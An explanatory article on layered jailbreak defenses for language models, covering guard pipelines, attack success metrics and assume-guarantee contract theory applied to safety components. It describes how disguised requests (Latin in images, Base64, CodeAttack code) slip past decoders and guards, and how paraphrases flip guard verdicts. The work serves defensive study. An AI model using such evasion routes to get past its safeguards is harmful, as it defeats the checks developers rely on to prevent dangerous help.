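# When safety components for language models compose and when their guarantees fail to combine

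## How layered defenses for language models are built and measured

A layered defense for a language model is a set of separately built safety components that stand between a user's request and the answer the user receives. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and many current models, known as vision-language models, also accept images. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, for instance with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. Users have found many ways around this training, called jailbreaks, which are prompts whose wording or format gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Developers therefore add further components. One classifier may screen requests, another may screen answers, and a separate step may rewrite a request before any classifier reads it. Security engineers call this approach defense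 in depth, and it means that no single layer has to be perfect, because an attack has to get past all of them.

How much protection the layers give together depends a good deal on what each one receives from the one before it.

### A question inside an image

Suppose a user uploads a picture containing the Latin sentence *Quot pedes habet aranea?* ("How many feet has a spider?") and types, "Please answer the question in the picture." This request is harmless, but someone who wanted dangerous instructions could also hide their request by writing it in a dead language and putting it in a picture. A defense therefore needs a way to determine what the user is asking for before the model answers.

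Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built a pipeline for this purpose around ordinary guards, which are classifiers that read a request or response and block it if it looks harmful. Many guards accept only text. Such a guard would receive only the typed line of the spider message, a polite request to answer a question in a picture, which looks harmless whatever the picture contains. Even a guard that received the Latin might have been trained mostly on plain English. The general problem, which Zhang and colleagues call the "decode gap", is that a guard classifies the surface form of a request, so a request it would block in plain words may pass in another form.

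Their pipeline first sends the message to the recover step. A vision-language model receives the image with a fixed instruction to transcribe all the text exactly, then describe anything else in one sentence. The same model will later answer the user, but at this point it only transcribes. For the spider picture, it might return the Latin sentence and a remark that a small cobweb fills one corner. The pipeline joins this transcription to the typed line to form the recovered text, *r*. If the user had sent no image, *r* would be the typed text alone.

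The next component is the decoder, which is unrelated to the decoder of a transformer network. The same vision-language model receives *r* with a second fixed instruction, to restate in one or two plain sentences what the text requests. It returns the decoded text *d*, "How many legs does a spider have?" The instruction also forbids the model to solve or comply with the request, because otherwise an attacker could obtain a harmful answer from the decoder itself.

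The guard then reads *d* and returns a verdict. If it flags the text, the pipeline stops the message and sends the user a fixed refusal. The reguard runs the same guard with the same prompt on *r*, because a restatement can lose clues that were in the original wording. The pipeline blocks the message if either run flags it.

The spider question passes both times, and the target model, the one that answers the user, finally replies "Eight." What it receives is the original message, picture and typed line together. It never receives *r* or *d*, which exist only for the guard's benefit. In symbols, let *t* be the typed text, *i* the image, *R* the recover step, *D* the decoder, *T* the target model, and let *G* equal 1 when the guard flags a text and 0 when it does not. Then

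$$r = t + R(i), \qquad d = D(r),$$

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} T(t,i) & \text{if } G(d)=0 \text{ and } G(r)=0,\\ \text{fixed refusal} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A mistake by the decoder can change the question the guard checks but not the one the target model answers. For example, if the decoder misread *aranea* and produced a question about sparrows, the guard would approve that question and the target model would still answer the original one about spiders.

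### Other components and current deployments

The pipeline above contains only some of the usual components. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defenses into six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. Refusal training belongs to the training stage. It is part of the target model, so it is present in the spider example even though it has no separate box. The guard and the reguard are both input guards.

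Input modification changes the prompt that the target model receives, for example by adding a standing safety instruction or a string optimized to make refusals more likely. The decoder described above also rewrites the request, but changes only the copy that the guard receives. Inference-stage defenses intervene inside the model while it generates text, for instance by steering its choice of words. Output refinement sends the draft answer to a second model, which may revise or reject it.

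An output guard reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful pairs. With the spider question, a text-only output guard would receive the typed line and the word "Eight", and could not tell what the answer referred to. It would often do better with a harmful request, because a user who disguises a question usually still wants a readable answer.

Developers of the most capable models now combine several of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model trained to refuse disallowed requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with monitors around it. For higher-risk uses, classifiers track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier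 also scans every conversation for the sensitive topics and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model, which can block a response. OpenAI may review, further restrict or ban accounts that reach defined risk thresholds. In biology, it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, or make them less likely to fail on the same inputs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement that combines refusal training, retrospective analysis of misuse, and classifiers that examine both requests and outputs. When a classifier blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign. This "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, is meant to ensure that a slightly successful jailbreak gets only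 into the margin and does not reach the dangerous material.

Developers change these layers over time. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported jailbreak and accepted more false alarms on routine programming. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a change to another safeguard cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version presents one underlying model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1. A developer who adds, removes or replaces a layer relies on some assumption about how the layers work together.

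### Four measures

The most common measure of a defense is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. An attack here means a method of disguise or persuasion, such as putting the request into an image, which a tester can apply to any request. Let *B* be the set of harmful requests, and let $s_a(b)$ equal 1 if attack *a* gets request *b* answered and 0 if it does not. Then

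$$\text{ASR}_a = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} s_a(b).$$

In most studies, another language model judges whether an answer is harmful. Luo and Han note that early judges, which looked for keywords, were often wrong, and that newer ones still label some harmless answers harmful and some harmful answers harmless.

Testers usually try several attacks, which raises the problem of how to combine the results. One option is to average the ASRs. Another is the ensemble ASR, the share of harmful requests that at least one attack in a fixed set *A* gets answered:

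$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\max_{a \in A} s_a(b).$$

The difference can be large. The following table gives invented results for two defenses, each tested with four attacks on the same five harmful requests, numbered 1 to 5.

| Attack | Requests answered under defense X | Requests answered under defense Y |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Set theory | 2 | 1, 2 |
| Computer code | 3 | 1 |
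| Text in an image | 4 | 1 |
| **Average ASR** | **20%** | **30%** |
| **Ensemble ASR** | **80%** | **40%** |

Under defense X, each attack succeeds on only one request in five, but that request is different for each attack, so someone who tried all four attacks would get answers to four of the five requests. Defense Y has a higher average ASR but a lower ensemble ASR, because its failures fall on the same two requests. The ensemble ASR is never lower than the average, and with *k* attacks it can be as much as *k* times the average, as it is for defense X.

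The ensemble figure is more relevant for a provider whose users can rephrase and retry. Adding an attack to the set can raise the figure but never lower it, so figures from different sets of attacks are not comparable, and an attack left out of the set is not counted. The figure also depends on the number of tries, so Luo and Han give competing attacks the same query budget, which means a method with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each. The figure does not account for the risk of being banned for retrying when a provider reviews accounts. Tests that score each message separately do not measure this protection either.

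A system that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, whether the refusal comes from a guard or the target model. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, its *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Over-refusal is often measured on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that mention a dangerous subject for an innocent reason. An over-refusal of 50 percent on such prompts does not mean that the system turns away half of its ordinary users. The measure also fits less neatly when a system sends a request to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer, though a less capable one.

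ASR and over-refusal both describe the whole system, while the block rate describes only the guard. It is the share of inputs that the guard stops, whatever the target model would have done. Zhang and colleagues obtain it by counting how often the guard's fixed refusal sentence appears, which requires no judge. Testers can compute it for both harmful and harmless inputs. If the guard stops 30 of 100 disguised harmful requests, and the target model refuses 50 of the remaining 70 and answers 20, the block rate is 30 percent and the ASR is 20 percent. The model refused those 50 because of its refusal training. On harmful inputs, the ASR can therefore never exceed 100 percent minus the block rate, but it may be far lower.

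### From the parts to the whole

Most published evidence concerns single components. Luo and Han observe that earlier studies tested defenses largely in isolation. Developers also report on separate layers. For example, the jailbreak evaluations in the robustness section of OpenAI's system card cover the main model without its production safeguards, although the company's red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tested the two together. Suppose that, in separate tests, a guard blocks most harmful requests in plain language, a decoder correctly restates most disguised requests, and the target model refuses most of what reaches it. What can we conclude about a pipeline that contains all three?

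Safety components would be modular if each had the same effect on safety whichever other components were present. A developer could then test each part once, add up the effects, and replace any part without retesting the rest. Strict modularity is too much to expect, if only because an attack success rate cannot fall below zero. Two guards that each lower it from 80 to 30 percent when used alone cannot each remove 50 points when used together. Under a weaker form of modularity, adding a component would never make the system less safe, and the better of two guards in isolation would remain the better one in every pipeline. A developer could then still reasonably pick the best component of each kind and stack them.

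Non-modularity means that a component's effect on safety depends on which other components are present. In its mild form it wastes effort. If a new guard stopped 60 of the 100 requests above instead of 30, but the target model would have refused the extra 30 anyway, the block rate would double and the ASR would remain at 20 percent. In its more serious form, a useful component does harm. For example, a guard might learn to block nearly everything written in Latin, including the spider question. If a decoder placed in front of it restates requests in English, the spider question now passes, which is an improvement, but so does a harmful request that the decoder has restated too mildly and that the guard would have stopped in the original Latin. Zhang and colleagues designed their recover-and-reguard experiment so that effects of this kind would show up in the guard's own decisions. The guard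 in the Latin example performed well only under the unstated assumption that requests would arrive in the language the user had chosen. Contract-based design, a method from embedded systems engineering, requires engineers to state such assumptions. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behavior that holds when the assumption does.

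## What contract theory proves about combined components

Contract theory studies when separately built parts, each correct under its own assumptions, form a correct whole. It began in software engineering in the 1980s, when Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, proposed "design by contract", in which the programmer who writes a routine states what must be true when another part of the program calls it and what will be true when it finishes. A square-root routine might require a non-negative number and guarantee an answer accurate to six decimal places. If the caller supplies −4, the guarantee does not apply and the error is in the calling code. Meyer drew on Floyd–Hoare logic, a 1960s method of reasoning about programs that attaches conditions to the points before and after each command.

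Such conditions suit a program that runs one command after another, but they do not suffice for parts that run at the same time and keep influencing each other. For these parts, *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) pairs each part's guarantee with an assumption about its environment, meaning everything it interacts with. Every part belongs to the environment of the others, so a proof that the whole system works can easily become circular.

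The problem matters commercially in embedded systems, the computers inside cars, aircraft and medical devices. A carmaker buys subsystems from suppliers who use different design methods and hardware, and may discover a mismatch only when it joins them. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a 2008 survey in which 63 percent of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late, compared with about 30 percent in architecture and specification. It identifies incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurring cause of failures between manufacturers and suppliers. The monograph unites earlier contract theories under one set of definitions, in which a contract specifies which components are acceptable and which environments they may face.

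### Behaviors, contracts and refinement

The theory starts from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of all conceivable behaviors. A behavior is a complete record of how the relevant quantities change over time. For a heated room, it could be one day's record of the true temperature and a sensor's reading. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, treat a component as the set of behaviors it can display. An accurate sensor is then the set of all records in which the reading stays close to the true temperature, however hot or cold the room gets. A property is the set of behaviors that meet some criterion, and a component *M* satisfies a property *P* if $M \subseteq P$. Joining two components means taking the intersection of their sets, because any behavior of the joined system must be possible for both.

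A contract is a pair of properties, $\mathcal{C} = (A, G)$. Here *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee (not the guard's verdict, as in the spider example). A component *E* is an acceptable environment for the contract if $E \subseteq A$. A component *M* implements the contract if it keeps to the guarantee in every acceptable environment, which comes to

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

An assumption does not constrain the environment. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a keyboard's designer may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard cannot prevent it. If the user does press two keys at once, the designer has guaranteed nothing about the result.

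The saturated form of a contract makes this explicit by replacing the guarantee *G* with $G \cup \neg A$, where $\neg A$ is the set of all behaviors that violate the assumption *A*. The acceptable environments and the implementations stay the same, but the test for an implementation *M* becomes $M \subseteq G$, where *G* is now the enlarged guarantee. The formulas below all apply to saturated contracts.

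Refinement is the relation that lets one contract stand in for another. A contract $\mathcal{C}' = (A', G')$ refines $\mathcal{C} = (A, G)$, written $\mathcal{C}' \preceq \mathcal{C}$, when

$$A \subseteq A' \quad\text{and}\quad G' \subseteq G.$$

The refined contract allows every environment that the original allows and permits no behavior that the original ruled out. For example, one sensor may be accurate to 0.1 degrees but work only between 10 and 30 degrees, while another is accurate to 0.5 degrees and works everywhere. Neither sensor's contract refines the other's, because the first works in fewer environments and the second is less accurate. Refinement leaves many pairs of components unranked, unlike a benchmark score, which ranks any two. This is one reason why the better of two guards in isolation may not be the better one in every pipeline.

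Sometimes one component has to meet several contracts at once, perhaps one that concerns its function and another its power use. Their conjunction is

$$\mathcal{C}_1 \wedge \mathcal{C}_2 = (A_1 \cup A_2,\; G_1 \cap G_2).$$

The combined contract takes the union of the two assumptions because the component must deliver the first guarantee whenever the first assumption holds, even if the second does not, and vice versa. It must therefore accept any environment that either contract accepts, not only those that both accept.

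### The composition formula

Composition concerns two different components joined into one system. Incer and colleagues define the composition of $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2$ as the most refined contract that every such joined system is sure to meet, whoever built the two parts. They also require that, in any environment the composite accepts, each part is an acceptable neighbor for the other. For saturated contracts the result is

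$$\mathcal{C}_1 \otimes \mathcal{C}_2 = (A, G), \quad\text{where}\quad G = G_1 \cap G_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg G.$$

In the joined system, both components' guarantees hold. The system's assumption has two parts. The first, $A_1 \cap A_2$, contains the behaviors that satisfy both components' assumptions. This part alone would be too strict, because it would require the outside world to provide things that one component already provides for the other.

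The second piece, $\neg G$, corrects this by adding the behaviors in which at least one guarantee fails. Two correct implementations never produce such a behavior together, so the composite assumption can safely include it, and the environment does not have to rule it out. The composite assumption excludes only behaviors that meet both saturated guarantees but break at least one of the original assumptions. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) describes the same set as the largest $A$ for which $A \cap G_1 \subseteq A_2$ and $A \cap G_2 \subseteq A_1$. This is the weakest assumption that, together with each component's guarantee, ensures what the other component assumes.

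### A sensor and a controller

In the heated room, let *e* be the sensor's largest error during the day, and let *v* be the largest distance of the true temperature from 20 degrees. The two suppliers offer these contracts:

- The sensor assumes nothing and guarantees $e \le 0.5$.
- The controller assumes $e \le 1$ and guarantees $v \le 2$.

Suppose the controller heats and cools the room so that the reading stays within 1 degree of 20. The true temperature differs from the reading by at most *e*, so *v* is at most $1 + e$. When *e* is at most 1, the room therefore stays within 2 degrees of the target, and the controller implements its contract.

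The sensor's contract is already saturated, because it has no assumption to break. The controller's guarantee becomes "$v \le 2$ or $e > 1$". The composite guarantee requires both this and $e \le 0.5$. An error of at most 0.5 excludes the escape clause $e > 1$, which leaves

$$G = \{\, e \le 0.5 \text{ and } v \le 2 \,\}.$$

The composite assumption contains every day on which $e \le 1$, $e > 0.5$ or $v > 2$. Any number is either at most 1 or greater than 0.5, so this covers all days. The sensor guarantees $e \le 0.5$, which satisfies the controller's assumption that $e \le 1$, so the customer gets a room within 2 degrees of the target without having to assume anything.

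Now a purchasing department replaces the sensor with a cheaper one that guarantees only $e \le 2$. The formula gives

$$G = \{\, e \le 2 \text{ and } (v \le 2 \text{ or } e > 1) \,\}, \qquad A = \{\, e \le 1 \text{ or } e > 2 \,\}.$$

Suppose the room reaches 22.8 degrees while the sensor shows 20.9. The error of 1.9 degrees is within the new sensor's guarantee but exceeds what the controller's supplier assumed, so neither component has broken its contract. Yet the room is 2.8 degrees too warm. The controller's guarantee, $v \le 2$, no longer holds, although the controller is unchanged and would pass every test it passed earlier.

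The new composite assumption also reveals the gap, because it excludes errors between 1 and 2 degrees. Since the sensor's error never exceeds 2 degrees, this amounts to assuming that it is at most 1 degree. No customer can ensure this from outside, because the sensor is inside the system.

| Sensor's guaranteed error | Refines the 0.5-degree contract? | Does the pair guarantee $v \le 2$? | Largest *v* with this particular controller |
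|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | No | Yes | 1.8 |
| 2 | No | No | 3 |

The 0.8-degree sensor does not refine the original contract, but the system still works because the controller tolerates more error than that contract allowed. Refinement is therefore sufficient for a safe replacement but not necessary. Someone can install the 0.3-degree sensor without knowing anything about the controller, but has to check what the controller's supplier assumed before installing the 0.8-degree one.

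The last column depends on knowledge of how this controller works. Another controller could meet the same contract and let the room drift by 10 degrees once the error passed 1. To let customers rely on the 3-degree figure, the supplier can offer a second contract that assumes $e \le 2$ and guarantees $v \le 3$. The conjunction of the two contracts guarantees a room within 2 degrees of the target when the error is at most 1, and within 3 degrees when it is at most 2. With the cheap sensor, the 3-degree guarantee holds unconditionally.

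The calculation can also run backwards. Given a contract for the whole system and one for a part already in hand, an operation called the quotient yields the contract for the missing part. Incer and colleagues give it as

$$\mathcal{C}/\mathcal{C}' = \big(A \cap G',\;\; (G \cap A') \cup \neg(A \cap G')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C} = (A, G)$ is the system's contract and $\mathcal{C}' = (A', G')$ the existing part's. For a room that must stay within 2 degrees and the controller above, the guarantee works out as $e \le 1$. That is the loosest sensor specification with which the purchasing department could have gone to market.

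### Why the parts can come from different suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer has a contract $\mathcal{C} = (A, G)$ for its product and finds two smaller contracts whose composition refines $\mathcal{C}$. It sends one to each of two suppliers, who work independently and each return a component that implements their own contract. A short proof shows that the assembled product implements $\mathcal{C}$.

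Because the contracts are saturated, the components $M_1$ and $M_2$ satisfy $M_1 \subseteq G_1$ and $M_2 \subseteq G_2$, so every behavior of the joined system lies in $G_1 \cap G_2$. The composition refines $\mathcal{C}$, so $G_1 \cap G_2 \subseteq G$, and the product satisfies its guarantee $G$.

It remains to show that neither component meets its contract merely because its assumption failed. Any behavior of the product in an acceptable environment lies in $A$, and refinement puts $A$ inside the composite assumption $(A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$. Both guarantees hold, so the behavior cannot lie in $\neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$. It must therefore lie in $A_1 \cap A_2$, so both components received what their suppliers assumed.

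A supplier can also improve its part later without the manufacturer having to retest the rest, provided the new contract refines the old one. If $\mathcal{C}_1'$ refines $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2'$ refines $\mathcal{C}_2$, then $\mathcal{C}_1' \otimes \mathcal{C}_2'$ refines $\mathcal{C}_1 \otimes \mathcal{C}_2$. This follows from the formula because smaller guarantees have a smaller intersection and both pieces of the composite assumption can only grow. In the 2015 version of the theory, Benveniste and colleagues add that the original two contracts must be compatible, meaning that the pair can operate in at least one environment. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalizes the theory in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and proves that the set formulas agree with the definitions based on implementations and environments.

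The method's usefulness is more contested. Lamport, one of its founders, later argued in *Composition* (1998) that splitting a system into components and reasoning about each separately is "of little use". He thought engineers should describe the whole system in one mathematical formula and use ordinary logic to divide up the proof. His objection is strongest when a single team designs everything and knows every part. It is weaker when someone builds a component without knowing where others will use it, or when an owner keeps replacing parts of a running system, because nobody can then write the single formula in advance. In those cases, the next engineer can learn what a component needs only from an explicit assumption.

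### Circular assumptions

The supplier of the sensor that works only between 10 and 30 degrees assumes that the room stays in that range and guarantees an error of at most 0.1. The controller's supplier assumes an error of at most 1 and guarantees a room between 18 and 22 degrees. Each guarantee satisfies the other supplier's assumption, but this alone does not prove that both guarantees hold, because each depends on the other.

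But both saturated contracts can hold on a day when the system fails. Suppose the room is at 35 degrees, far outside the sensor's range, and the sensor shows 20. The controller receives a reading of the ideal temperature and does nothing. The sensor's contract permits the wrong reading because the room was too hot, and the controller's contract permits the hot room because the reading was wrong. The composite assumption excludes this day because it lies in $G_1 \cap G_2$ but not in $A_1 \cap A_2$, so the manufacturer must assume that its own two parts will not fail together.

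*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates the problem with two processes. One sets a variable *c* to the value of *d*, the other sets *d* to the value of *c*, and both variables start at 0. If each process guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming the other's is, then it is correct to conclude that both stay at 0. But suppose each process instead guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1, assuming the other's does. Each process still meets its contract, because it would copy a 1 from the other variable. When they run together, though, neither variable ever becomes 1, because both processes only copy zeros.

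The two cases differ in whether a violation happens at a particular moment. "Always 0" is a safety property, which means that any failure happens at a particular moment. For both processes to fail, one would have to fail first, or both at once, and at that moment no earlier failure by the other would have released either from its guarantee. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. There is no moment at which it has definitely failed, so the argument about which process fails first does not apply. For a language model, "never give a harmful answer" is a safety property and "answer every harmless question eventually" is a liveness property.

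To make the argument valid, Abadi and Lamport strengthen the contract so that if the environment satisfies the assumption through step *n*, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step $n+1$. This rules out the overheated room, provided that the room starts the day at 20 degrees with an accurate reading. The temperature can leave the range only after an inaccurate reading, and a reading can be inaccurate only after the temperature has left the range, so neither ever happens. The engineers must still show that the real sensor and controller satisfy this stronger contract.

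In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) study networks of agents that each have a local goal and make assumptions about their neighbors. Without relying on the extra step, they prove that the local contracts secure the overall goal if and only if every local goal fits the neighbors' assumptions and there is no cycle of groups of agents in which each group can violate an assumption that the next makes about it. Engineers already knew that these conditions were sufficient, and the paper shows that they are also necessary. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a program for computing with contracts, conservatively returns an error when two components feed each other and both sets of assumptions depend on what the components receive.

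The pipeline in the spider example avoids this problem because it runs in one direction, from the user's message to the answer. A system that feeds a model's output back into its later inputs may still have the problem.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem can be used only if someone can write a specification that settles, for every conceivable behavior, whether it belongs to *A* and whether it belongs to *G*. "An error of at most 0.5 degrees" meets this standard, but "a comfortable room" does not until someone defines it in numbers. The two contracts also have to describe behaviors in the same terms. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) deals with robots in which the top layer plans which regions to visit and the bottom layer sets motor torques. The layers' contracts could not fit together without explicit translations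 between these descriptions, which the paper defines.

Some precise requirements do not fit either. Contracts apply to each run of a system separately, so they can limit the average response time within one run but not the average over all possible runs, as Abadi and Lamport note. Incer Romeo (2022) observes in *The Algebra of Contracts* that several security requirements have the same problem. For example, checking whether a system leaks a secret requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret. An attack success rate likewise describes many requests together, so contracts that hold only with a certain probability need additional arithmetic.

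The proof also assumes that each component implements its contract, which has to be established separately. A test can show that a component violates its contract, but no number of passed tests proves that it never will. For a thermometer the remaining doubt is usually small, because an engineer can compare it with a reference instrument across its range, and physics gives good reason to expect that a device accurate at 19 and 21 degrees is also accurate at 20. The contract itself does not supply this knowledge of how thermometers behave between the tested points.

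Finally, the interface descriptions have to include every influence that matters. Abadi and Lamport define a specification as a description of the interface between a system and its environment, and leave out internal mechanisms. Suppose the sensor and the heater share a power supply, and the voltage drops whenever the heater switches on, which makes the sensor read 3 degrees low. On the supplier's bench, with steady power, the sensor never erred by more than 0.5 degrees. The contracts cover only temperatures and readings, so the formula still yields a room within 2 degrees of the target, and that conclusion is wrong. An engineer can fix this by adding the voltage to the description of a behavior and to the sensor's assumption, but only after realizing that the voltage matters. Benveniste and colleagues traced failures between manufacturers and suppliers to missing information, including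 information about interference through shared resources. The spider pipeline also has an unrecorded path. The target model receives the picture itself, so anything the transcription missed can affect the answer without appearing in the text that the guard reads.

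## What the decoder, guard, reguard and target model must each assume and guarantee

Writing contracts for the spider pipeline first requires knowing exactly when the pipeline fails. Let *x* be the user's original message, including any image. As before, the pipeline computes *r* and then *d*, refuses if $G(d) = 1$ or $G(r) = 1$, and otherwise lets the target model answer *x*. The order of the two checks does not affect the outcome, because a flag from either leads to the same refusal.

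### When the pipeline fails

Let *H* be the set of harmful messages, and let $C(x)$ equal 1 if the target model complies with *x*, meaning that it would give a harmful answer if it received the message. The pipeline fails on *x* exactly when

$$x \in H, \quad G(d) = 0, \quad G(r) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad C(x) = 1.$$

So the message must be harmful, both checks must pass it, and the target model must comply. It follows that the pipeline never answers a harmful message if

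$$\text{for every } x \in H: \quad G(d) = 1 \;\text{ or }\; G(r) = 1 \;\text{ or }\; C(x) = 0.$$

The pipeline is safe exactly when this condition holds, because the condition is the negation of failure. At least one of three barriers must stop each harmful message, but no single barrier has to stop them all. A guard that misses every harmful request in Latin does no damage if the target model refuses all of those requests. Because the condition applies to each message, success rates alone cannot show whether it holds. If each barrier stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, the pipeline may stop all 100 or only 90, depending on whether the barriers miss the same ones.

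A harmless message, by contrast, must get past every barrier. The spider question gets an answer only if the guard passes *d*, the reguard passes *r* and the target model agrees to reply, so one mistake is enough to cause a refusal. Adding a barrier creates another chance to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so if a contract mentioned only harmful requests, the system could easily meet it by refusing everything.

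### A contract for each component

The table below gives each component one duty for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. We derived these duties from the pipeline's design. Zhang and colleagues do not describe their pipeline in terms of contracts.

| Component | Assumption | Duty towards harmful requests | Duty towards harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover step | A transcription and a one-sentence description can convey whatever in the image matters to the request. | Put into *r* everything in the image that the target model could use to work out the request. | Add nothing alarming that the image does not contain. |
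| Decoder | *r* contains everything the target model could use to work out the request. | State in *d* any harmful request that the target model would find in *x*, without refusing or answering it. | Do not make the request sound more harmful than it is. |
| Guard | *d* states what the target model will understand, in wording that the guard can judge reliably. | Flag *d*. | Pass *d*. |
| Reguard | *r* includes the content of any image and has a language and format that the guard can judge reliably. | Flag *r*. | Pass *r*, even if its language or format is unusual. |
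| Target model | *x* has a form that the model's refusal training covers. | Refuse, or reply without giving harmful help. | Answer *x*. |

As in the composition formula, one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. The guard stops every harmful message when it reads *d* if the recover step, the decoder and the guard all meet their contracts, the image is of the kind the recover step assumes, and the guard can judge the decoder's plain wording. The reguard does not need the decoder, but it needs the recover step whenever there is an image. Both runs of the guard can therefore fail for the same reason, for example if the transcription omits faint lettering that the target model can still read.

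*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler contract for a guard and its target model. The guard attaches its verdict and a short explanation to the user's prompt instead of blocking it, and the target model decides how to respond. The guard must flag a harmful request with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the target model must respond safely to a flagged one with probability at least $1-\beta$. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most $\beta$ higher than if the same guard blocked flagged requests outright. The guard's miss rate $\alpha$ does not appear in this bound because both pipelines miss the same requests. The result therefore compares the two designs but does not show that either is safe.

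Their contract sets no requirement for handling harmless requests, although their own measurements show why one is needed. On their test prompts, Llama Guard 3 classified 96 percent of harmful and 57 percent of harmless inputs correctly, while WildGuard classified 89 and 92 percent correctly. Because each guard does better on a different kind of input, neither guard's record would support a contract that refines the other's.

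### The guard judges one text and the target model answers another

The guard judges *d*, but the target model answers *x*. The decoder must therefore preserve the request as the target model will interpret it, which may differ from a careful human's reading of *x*. Many decoding errors do no harm. For example, if the decoder turns one harmful request into another, the guard should still flag it. An error is dangerous when *d* reads as harmless but the target model still recovers the harmful request from *x*.

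Zhang and colleagues give an example of an attack called CodeAttack, which puts the words of a harmful request in reverse order in a list inside a Python program and asks the model to complete the program. Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model that served as both decoder and target, restated one such prompt as a request for a function that joins the elements of a list into a sentence and uses the sentence to guide "a main task". This is a fair description of the program, but it omits the harmful request itself. The guard passed it, and the target model completed the code and gave a harmful answer.

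A decoder summarizes its input, always compressing it and often translating it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists as an open problem whether safety policies "remain invariant" under these operations, and says that current defenses "rarely compose".

A developer could avoid the mismatch by sending the target model *d* in place of *x*, so that the guard and the target model receive the same text. This would make the pipeline safer against bad decoding but worsen its answers to harmless requests. Any mistake by the decoder would carry over into the answer, so the user who asked about spiders might be told about sparrows. A two-sentence restatement also cannot reproduce a long contract or a photograph that the user wants to discuss.

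### The decoder has to keep up with the target model

How well the decoder must recover disguised requests depends on the target model. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL, as decoder, recovered none of 100 harmful requests written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This mattered little, because the same model, as an undefended target, gave a harmful answer to only one of them. With requests disguised by CodeAttack, it recovered 4 of 100 as decoder but gave harmful answers to 59 as an undefended target.

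The CodeAttack figures also show that a model used as both decoder and target may not read equally well in both roles. The decoder has to state the request in one or two sentences, while the target can work through the program at length and discover the request along the way.

If the decoder is a separate model, replacing the target model can break the decoder's contract. Suppose neither the decoder nor the target model can read Old Norse. Requests in Old Norse then get past the guard but obtain nothing useful. If the developer installs a more capable target model that can read them, those requests begin to succeed, although the decoder and guard have not changed. *Jailbroken* (2023) anticipated this problem by arguing for "safety-capability parity", which means that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because attackers will otherwise exploit abilities the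 mechanisms lack.

Refusal training can interfere with decoding as well. A decoder that refuses to restate a harmful request may return an empty text, which leaves the guard nothing to flag. When Zhang and colleagues tried a decoder about ten times larger, they first checked for this with 40 disguised harmful requests, and it restated all 40. A developer who later gave that decoder stricter refusal training would have to repeat the check. A malfunctioning guard is less dangerous in this pipeline because the software treats any verdict it cannot parse as a flag.

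### Tests on plain text do not cover the decoder's wording

Even if the decoder restates every request faithfully, the guard may fail. Its developers probably tested it on prompts that people wrote, but it now receives sentences in the decoder's style, and guards respond to style as well as meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guards on paraphrases and found that their verdicts often changed. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Depending on the guard, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36 to 75 percent of texts confidently rated unsafe. For texts confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1 percent for every guard.

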